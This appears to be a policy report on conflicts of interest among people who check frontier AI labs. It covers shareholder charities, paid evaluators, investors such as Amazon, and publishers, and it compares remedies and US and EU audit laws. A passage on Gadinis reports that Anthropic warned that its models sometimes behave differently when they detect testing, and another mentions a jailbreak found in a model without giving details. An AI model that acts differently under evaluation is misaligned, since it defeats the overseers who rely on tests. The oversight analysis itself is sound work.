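Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the largest fund it has financed so far. The company gave it 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Anthropic owns the fund, so a grant from it would come from the company itself. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start making grants.

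The fund may also grow as Anthropic does, because the board can add another 2% of the company to it each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% from a set baseline, reportedly the offer price of $83 a share. The fund is worth about $70 billion at that price. At $124.50 a share, its present shares would be worth $105 billion, and another 2% of the company would add more than $40 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the money available to the fund's grantees.

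About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme and have pledged an estimated $23 billion of shares. At $95 a share, the company would add roughly $53 billion. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds 3,000, and the charity gets 4,000 shares worth $332,000 at the offer price.

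Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) lists global health and animal welfare among the likely causes. But even 1% of the employees' pledges and the company's match would be about $760 million, which is a large sum for safety groups because they are small.

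Some early investors in Anthropic are already major funders of safety research. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna formed Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014. Pollard writes that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The stake could still affect grants if that nonprofit, or one it supports, pays for safety work. Coefficient Giving bans its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but that rule applies to the staff's own money.

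The two charities that gave Dario Amodei the voting rights on their Anthropic shares cannot take those rights back, as Rijo found in the company's filings. The charities keep a shareholder's financial interest but cannot vote for more caution, even if they come to think Anthropic is behaving dangerously.

The OpenAI Foundation differs from other donors because it controls OpenAI as well as making safety grants. An evaluator that it pays may have to criticise decisions made by directors whom the Foundation appointed. However, the Foundation's giving is less sensitive to OpenAI's value. The $1 billion giving plan that Associated Press (2026) covered in March is 0.6% of the $167 billion that the Foundation's stake was worth at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI lost half its value, the stake could fund more than 80 years of grants at $1 billion a year, provided the Foundation could turn the shares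 into cash.

### How a share price reaches a grantee

Suppose a safety nonprofit has a budget of $10 million a year and gets $4 million of it from a charity. The charity keeps all its wealth in Anthropic shares and gives away a fixed percentage of their value each year. If the nonprofit publishes a report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 5%, its grant falls by $200,000, or 2% of its budget. An accident that cut the share price by 40% would reduce the grant by $1.6 million.

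The nonprofit owns no shares, but its grant gives it the same mixed incentive as Amazon's stake, with the same threshold of 12.5%.

The goodwill of the charity's managers probably matters more. If the report created a 10% risk that they would end the grant, the expected loss would be $400,000 a year, twice the loss from the lower share price. They might end it because the report angered them, or because they sincerely thought it exaggerated the danger.

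A charity can mostly protect itself from changes in the share price by selling its shares as soon as it gets them and holding cash or a wide range of investments. But many of Anthropic's donors cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the value of their planned donations will move with the market until then. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's fund, the staff pledges and the company's match were together worth about $156 billion early on the first day of trading. Using the same method, Canelakes put them at about $144 billion four days later. The $12 billion drop is larger than the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

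METR's ban on donations from lab employees removes the most obvious route for this money. The ban also seems to cover gifts made through a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants, because the employee would still direct the gift. But METR accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and Transformer expects Longview to attract donations from Anthropic's staff. If an employee gave to such a fund and its managers chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift. It is unclear whether METR or its funders keep that money separate.

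Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. The version published in February 2026 requires independent reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer could meet that requirement, as ordinarily read, while relying on donors who own Anthropic shares. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to act as reviewers, Transformer reports. Karnofsky co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

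### The case for accepting the money

The best argument for these donations is that few others fund the work. Coefficient Giving's predecessor funded AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2025 Coefficient acknowledged that it provided a large share of the field's charitable money, and asked for more funders to "correct our blind spots". If safety groups refused every donor with a tie to a lab, they might depend even more on that one funder, and some would close. A biased evaluator may be more useful than none if readers know about the bias.

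Thousands of Anthropic employees could become donors, giving the field a wider range of funders than it has had before. No single employee could then punish a group for its criticism by withdrawing a grant. But a fall in Anthropic's share price would make all these donors poorer at once, so a group with hundreds of them would still have much of its income tied to one company.

Many donors who work at the labs may want grantees to be critical of them. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to the movement that many of these donors support. People who sign such a statement, even though a slowdown could reduce the value of their own shares, may well fund research that embarrasses their employer. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has often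 criticised this kind of philanthropy, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry.

The movement that the labs' staff have supported also criticises the labs in public. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic before it listed its shares in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company two months earlier over safety.

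This split makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's wealth has silenced the safety movement, but it is weaker evidence about grantees. Nolan does not report that the critics had received money from Anthropic's shareholders, and Coxon was a former employee rather than an outside evaluator. Most of the promised money has also not arrived yet, which limits what anyone can conclude. Researchers could run a better test after spring 2027 by comparing what groups write about Anthropic before and after they start receiving large gifts from its staff.

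Transformer is a small example of a grantee that has scrutinised its funders. Coefficient Giving is its main funder, yet in an article on whether Anthropic-linked donations would compromise safety groups, Transformer quoted Coefficient's critics and disclosed the funding.

Donors can also influence the field by choosing which groups to fund, even if they don't change what any grantee says. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may instead think the group's work is ineffective. But if donors with lab shares tend to prefer groups that test models over groups that want to halt development, the testers will hire more people and publish more. The public would then hear less from people who think no test is good enough, even if every tester is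 honest.

### Access to the models

Evaluators need cooperation from the lab as well as money. Anyone can test a model after its release, but only the lab can provide an unreleased version, turn off its safeguards or explain how it was trained. A lab can refuse to do any of this unless the law requires it.

Limited access can make even an honest evaluation unreliable. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* quotes the team's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training to bring out a model's abilities).

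Labs can also affect what the public learns from a test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use private information. They propose four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo or other evaluators, which would gain business if labs adopted the proposals. But METR's own agreements support the claim that labs can influence publication.

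Under some of its earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to the lab for approval. It won better terms for a pilot in early 2026, in which several companies gave it private information for a joint report. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company could veto the report, but any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

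A lab's undisclosed exit could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose five labs take part, METR finds a serious problem at one, and that lab leaves. The published report would accurately describe four labs without serious problems, but readers would not know about the fifth. Because the report would not disclose an exit, outsiders cannot tell whether any company left.

Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators can say between reports. METR (2026) tells its staff, "Don’t comment on labs based on non-public info." Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules guard against leaks that could help attackers or competitors, and no lab would share its secrets without them. But they may leave the people who know most about a model's dangers least free to discuss them. Adler, by contrast, can speak freely about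 Anthropic but has no reported access to its unreleased models.

For most evaluators, losing access to a lab's models would cost far more than a fall in the value of a small shareholding. Suppose an evaluator with a $10 million budget owned $100,000 of Anthropic shares. A report that cut the share price by 5% would cost the evaluator $5,000. If a fifth of its work depended on access to Anthropic's models, and the report created a 10% risk of losing that access, the expected loss would be $200,000 of work, 40 times as much.

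The risk may be smaller for a well-known evaluator. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single lab could shut it down by refusing access. A lab that dropped METR after a critical report would also attract suspicion. Anthropic would find it particularly embarrassing to withdraw its October 2026 promise to give METR access similar to its own employees'. A new company with one or two clients has much less protection.

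Owning shares in a lab and depending on it for access may bias evaluators in different ways. A shareholder gains if the lab does well, so the shares can influence every judgement about how serious a flaw is. An evaluator who fears losing access may judge a flaw accurately but agree to leave out a detail, test a narrower question or wait until after the launch.

Disclosure rules can cover both problems. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators "signal any potential conflicts of interest" in producing and reporting their results. These disclosures should include free tokens, any right the lab had to review the report, and whether the evaluator hopes to test the next model.

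Evaluators would lose almost nothing if they were banned from owning shares in AI labs, but they cannot give up access to unreleased models as easily. Researchers who test only public models can publish their findings without a lab's approval, but they find problems only after customers can already use the model, as Amazon's researchers did when they found a jailbreak in Fable 5.

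## Which safeguards work when a checker has a stake?

A safeguard can remove a checker's stake, keep the person who holds it out of the decision, warn other people about it, or give the checker a stronger reason to speak up. Removing the stake can make outside reports and sanctions more likely, but it can also weaken the checker's incentive to look for flaws and tell the lab about them.

### Bans and size limits

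A ban on owning shares, like the one for financial auditors, is easy to check and removes the bias that shares cause, whether or not the holder is aware of it.

A ban on equity stakes has almost no downside for evaluators, but it would have a much larger one if it covered the companies that finance the labs. Amazon and Nvidia supplied $80 billion of the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026. If Amazon had to sell its Anthropic shares, it would also lose one of its reasons to test Claude. In the earlier example, those shares justified spending up to $430 million on testing each model. Without them, Amazon would test mainly to protect its own systems, customers and reputation, and it would still risk losing resale fees and a cloud contract.

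Limiting the size of a checker's stake preserves some of its incentive to look for problems. If Amazon's stake in Anthropic fell from 14.6% to 5%, and the chance of an accident were 10%, Amazon's financial incentive against an outside report would fall from $1.6 billion to about $550 million. Amazon would still have a financial reason to stay silent whenever the chance of an accident was below 12.5%, but a smaller gain in reputation from reporting could outweigh it. The Moody's evidence also suggests that bias grows with the size of a stake.

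A limit on the percentage of a lab that a holder may own would not cover the small publisher with a quarter of its wealth in Anthropic shares. A limit on the share of the holder's wealth invested in the lab would cover it, but someone would have to keep revaluing the shares, because a stake worth 2% of a publisher's wealth would grow to about 9% if the lab's value rose fivefold.

### Shares without votes

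Non-voting shares stop an investor from controlling a lab but don't change what the investor gains or loses. With or without votes, Amazon's stake loses $14.60 for every $100 fall in the value of Anthropic's existing shares, so Amazon has the same financial reason to keep quiet about safety problems.

Non-voting shares stop Amazon from voting out directors who want to delay a model. This protects safety decisions inside the lab but does not preserve Amazon's own willingness to check the lab. Without votes, an investor that reports a flaw privately may also find it harder to insist on a fix.

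### Recusal, blind trusts and separate teams

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. It works best when only one person has the conflict and somebody equally qualified can take over. An evaluator with 20 testers can probably spare one who owns Anthropic shares, but an evaluator with three might lose its only expert on cyberattacks.

Recusing one person cannot remove a conflict of interest that the whole organisation shares. The University of Pennsylvania kept James Wilson from treating patients in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, but the university also owned shares in Wilson's company. Similarly, Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so replacing one Amazon manager with another would not remove the conflict.

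In a blind trust, a trustee manages investments without telling their owner what it buys or sells. The owner still knows what went in, so the trust becomes blind only as the trustee replaces those investments. A blind trust may suit an official with shares in many companies, but it could not hide a stake like Amazon's, which appears in Anthropic's prospectus. No experiment seems to have tested whether blind trusts make officials more impartial.

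A company can also separate the staff who check a lab from those who manage the company's investment in it. Amazon's security researchers could then test Claude without answering to the executives in charge of the Anthropic partnership. But separating staff did not prevent bias at Moody's or at the Chinese newspapers with ties to business groups.

Anthropic's public offering shows that such barriers are hard to enforce. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic told some of the 22 banks selling its shares to use only four senior bankers each, and that the banks found a way around the rule. Anthropic also asked some senior bank officers to keep core deal staff from working with rivals such as OpenAI for six months after the listing, and at least one banker refused to sign.

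The four-banker rule was probably meant to prevent leaks rather than bias, but another precaution would be useful for safety. Anthropic shared documents on a platform that recorded who opened each page. If a cloud company kept a similar record of who had seen a safety finding, an outside auditor could later tell whether someone had held it back.

Separating the investment team from the security team usually fails at the level of the chief executive, who is responsible for both. Andy Jassy was responsible for Amazon's investment in Anthropic and also decided to speak to the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak. Amazon could adopt a standing rule letting its security team tell the government, without Jassy's permission, about any serious flaw that a lab has not fixed within, say, two weeks.

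### Disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and lets the checker keep both the stake and the job, but it can make biased advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of jars of coins and paid them for accuracy. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but an adviser who had examined it closely suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The researchers told only some guessers about the incentive to push guesses up.

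Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, and the guesses averaged about $14. When advisers were paid for high guesses and the guessers didn't know, the advisers suggested about $20 and the guesses averaged about $17. When the guessers knew about the incentive, the advisers suggested about $24 and the guesses averaged about $18. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra $4 of exaggeration.

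*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel that the warning has given them permission to be biased. The paper also found that people correct for biased advice better when they can compare it directly with unbiased advice. Readers of an Amazon report on Claude might therefore learn more from a second report by an evaluator with no stake in Anthropic than from a note disclosing Amazon's stake.

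Other experiments have produced mixed results on how harmful disclosure is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm outside the laboratory. But they argue that the experiments with encouraging results often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was deliberately lying. A tester who sincerely underestimates a danger would be much harder to spot.

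In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring in AI testing because evaluators' clients are often the labs, and an evaluator may win more work by pleasing a lab than by earning the public's trust.

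None of these experiments involved an AI model, and some AI findings are much easier to check than a guess about a jar. If an evaluator publishes its test, another evaluator can repeat it, which makes it harder to exaggerate the results.

However, disclosure does little when an investor stays silent about a flaw, because the investor publishes no report in which to mention its shares. With a register of large stakes, regulators would at least know which companies to question.

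### Random assignment and pooled payment

A lab that chooses and pays its own evaluator can pick a lenient one or threaten to hire another. Random assignment prevents the lab from picking, and payment from a common fund removes the threat of a lost fee. In the Gujarat trial, a package that included both measures cut false reports by 80%. Such a system would encourage hired evaluators to test thoroughly and report honestly, but it would not affect an investor's own tests.

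The labs could afford to fund evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting and technology company, to place evaluators inside the lab. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, enough to cover the budgets of 40 evaluation organizations that each spend $5 million a year.

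Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large AI developers share the cost of the state office that oversees them, which is a possible model for a levy.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange than the money. If only three organisations could test for a particular danger, a lab would be assigned each one about a third of the time, so it would still have reason to cultivate all three. Labs might also refuse to show their secrets to an evaluator they had not chosen, unless the law required them to.

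### Sharing the gains

Record labels that promise artists part of the proceeds from their Spotify shares have less reason to accept shares in place of royalties. A publisher could make its writers the same promise before taking shares in an AI lab. This could make the deal fairer, because the writers would be less likely to lose money from it, but it could also weaken scrutiny, because they would profit when the lab did well. A reporter with a claim on $10,000 of Anthropic shares, for example, would have a personal reason to avoid a damaging story.

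This safeguard would not work much better for a cloud company. If Amazon passed half the gains and losses on its Anthropic shares to the public, its incentive to stay silent would fall from $1.6 billion to $800 million. But the public would then share the conflict of interest, as it would under the proposals for a government stake.

### A legal duty to report

A duty to report protects outside reports most directly, because it penalizes withholding findings. It needs to come with compulsory tests, or an investor may respond by testing less, as in the reporting model.

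The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from hiding a flaw. If Amazon's shares gave it a $1.6 billion incentive to hide one, and the authorities had a one-in-four chance of finding out, the fine would have to be $6.4 billion to cancel the incentive. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would fine labs up to $1 million a day for most violations. At that rate, it would take more than 17 years of concealment to reach $6.4 billion. The threat of prison or public disgrace might do more to deter the executives who decide.

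The table summarises how each remedy would affect an investor whose stake favours silence, except where it names another kind of checker.

| Remedy | Looking for dangers and telling the lab | Telling outsiders and sanctioning the lab | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on holdings | Can discourage both | Encourages both, but business ties remain | Less investment, fewer eligible experts |
| Size limit | Discourages both slightly | Encourages both slightly | Repeated valuations |
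| Non-voting shares | Little effect | No effect on the motive | Less power to insist on a fix |
| Recusal, blind trusts | Help if only a few individuals have a conflict | The same | Loss of expertise |
| Separate teams | May help researchers work freely | Weak if one executive decides | Extra staff and records |
| Disclosure | Little effect | Helps readers judge a report, but may increase its bias | Small |
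| Random assignment, pooled payment | Encourage hired evaluators to test properly | Encourage honest reports by hired evaluators | A levy and wider access to secrets |
| Sharing gains | Little effect | Can give more people a reason for silence | Part of the profit |
| Duty to report | Can discourage testing unless tests are compulsory | Encourages outside reports | Compliance and false alarms |

### What the law requires of evaluators

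California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law all regulate the largest AI developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's AI policy working group had recommended outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's original law included a yearly outside audit, but legislators later removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

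Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires yearly audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. On an ordinary reading, the rule on financial interests would stop Amazon from auditing Anthropic, and would have stopped Scale AI from auditing Meta. It probably would not disqualify a nonprofit whose donors own Anthropic shares.

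The Illinois audit checks only whether a lab follows its own safety framework, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes. A lab with weak rules could pass by obeying them. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without clear national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*.

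The European Union has a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign the code must have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European think tank interface had proposed allowing only the second exemption, and only after a four-week search.

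The European code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator with a small shareholding could argue that it does not depend on the company, whereas under the Illinois law it would clearly have a financial interest.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same test as Illinois for a yearly audit. A bipartisan group introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit report would have to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. This suggests that an individual tester could own shares in the lab if the report disclosed them.

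The largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge both whether the lab's safety measures were adequate and whether the lab followed them. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not delay or veto it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which would make it harder to retaliate against them but also give them less reason to avoid careless work.

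None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require outside audits.

| Rule | Outside check | Does it restrict shareholding by the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Required of signatories, with two exemptions | Not by name; bars financial dependence |
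| California SB 53 | Not required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Yes, as a financial interest |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest labs | Yes, as a financial interest |

The RAISE Act requires a privately owned lab to tell the state about anyone with a stake of at least 5%, but a publicly traded lab must name only owners of at least 50%. OpenAI would therefore have to list Microsoft and SoftBank, while Anthropic would not have to list Amazon or Google. Amazon's and Google's stakes are already public because of Anthropic's stock market filings, but the rule was not written with minority investors in mind.

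Neither the RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act would have made Amazon report the jailbreak it found in Fable 5. Both put the duty to report safety incidents on the developer. They also define an incident as something like stolen model weights, actual harm or loss of control, so a flaw that researchers find in a test would not normally qualify. Amazon could still have reported the jailbreak voluntarily, because both Acts provide a reporting channel open to the public.

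Amazon's engineers might not have had much legal protection either. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but it may not cover employees of a company that only hosts or invests in a model. New York removed whistleblower protections from its bill.

### Two proposals for independent evaluators

Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's unusual governance can protect its promises but cannot ensure that the company keeps them. Gadinis credits Anthropic with writing careful rules and explaining its decisions, but considers monitoring its weak point. People inside a company often know about a failure long before outsiders do and hide it, as happened at Enron in 2001 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

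Gadinis thinks the danger is greater at an AI lab. Anthropic has warned investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, that it does not monitor every use of them, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Managers could therefore miss a failure even if they had no wish to hide it. An evaluator needs access to the lab's staff and systems as well as independence from its owners.

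Accenture's evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training and question the people who decide how to release it. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Working inside the lab every day could also make them more sympathetic to it, just as the German auditors proposed smaller corrections for clients they felt close to. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies.

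The auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at the auditing institute AVERI, has more detailed rules on independence. The lead auditor could own no direct stake in the lab and would have to disclose indirect ones, such as shares held through a fund. Other members of the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them. The framework also calls for waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and public registers of auditors' financial ties.

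The framework would ban payment that depends on an audit's result and discourage auditors from relying heavily on one client. Other professions often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit because there are few leading labs. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 towards a system in which labs no longer pay their own auditors. In September, Anthropic still described the funding of independent evaluation as unsettled.

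Letting some auditors keep their shares is a compromise, made because few people are qualified to do the work. Many of the people who understand advanced models used to work at a lab and still own shares in it. If the lab is private, they may be unable to sell quickly. Excluding them could leave too few auditors, and those who remained might miss flaws that a former insider would recognise.

But the coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure alone is a weak safeguard for these people. A better one, from Brundage and colleagues, is to hire recent lab employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. A former Anthropic engineer with shares could, for example, measure how often a particular jailbreak works, and a colleague without shares could repeat the measurement. Someone with no stake would then decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

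### Three remedies for three checkers

The right remedy depends on what the checker would lose by speaking up. Suppose Amazon, a small publisher and a paid evaluator each learn of a flaw in Claude that has a 10% chance of causing an accident, and an outside report would lower Anthropic's value by 5%. Based on the figures in the earlier examples, reporting the flaw would cost Amazon an expected $1.6 billion on its shares plus perhaps $4 billion in cloud profits. The publisher risks only its $5 million of Anthropic shares, and the evaluator risks only a contract that supplies 40% of its budget.

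| Checker | Expected cost of an outside report | With a ban on shares | With random assignment and pooled payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5.6 billion | $4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Publisher | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Paid evaluator | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |

A ban on shares would work well for the publisher. If it took cash in advance for its articles, it could run the story and keep the $30,000 from new subscribers. A legal duty to report would work poorly, because it could force journalists to give the government information from confidential sources.

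Random assignment and pooled payment suit the evaluator. It should also accept a ban on owning shares in labs, which would cost it nothing, and a duty to report imminent dangers, which would stop a lab from bargaining for the evaluator's silence. It would still need a legal right of access to models, because otherwise the lab could punish it by withholding the next one.

For Amazon, a duty to test and report is the best of the three safeguards. Selling its shares would remove less than a third of the expected cost, and no common fund could replace its cloud business. The duty would make it risky for Amazon to stay silent, and it might reduce the $4 billion, because Anthropic could hardly blame Amazon for obeying the law. It should cover flaws that others can reproduce, so that Amazon's executives have little discretion to dismiss a danger as too minor to report.
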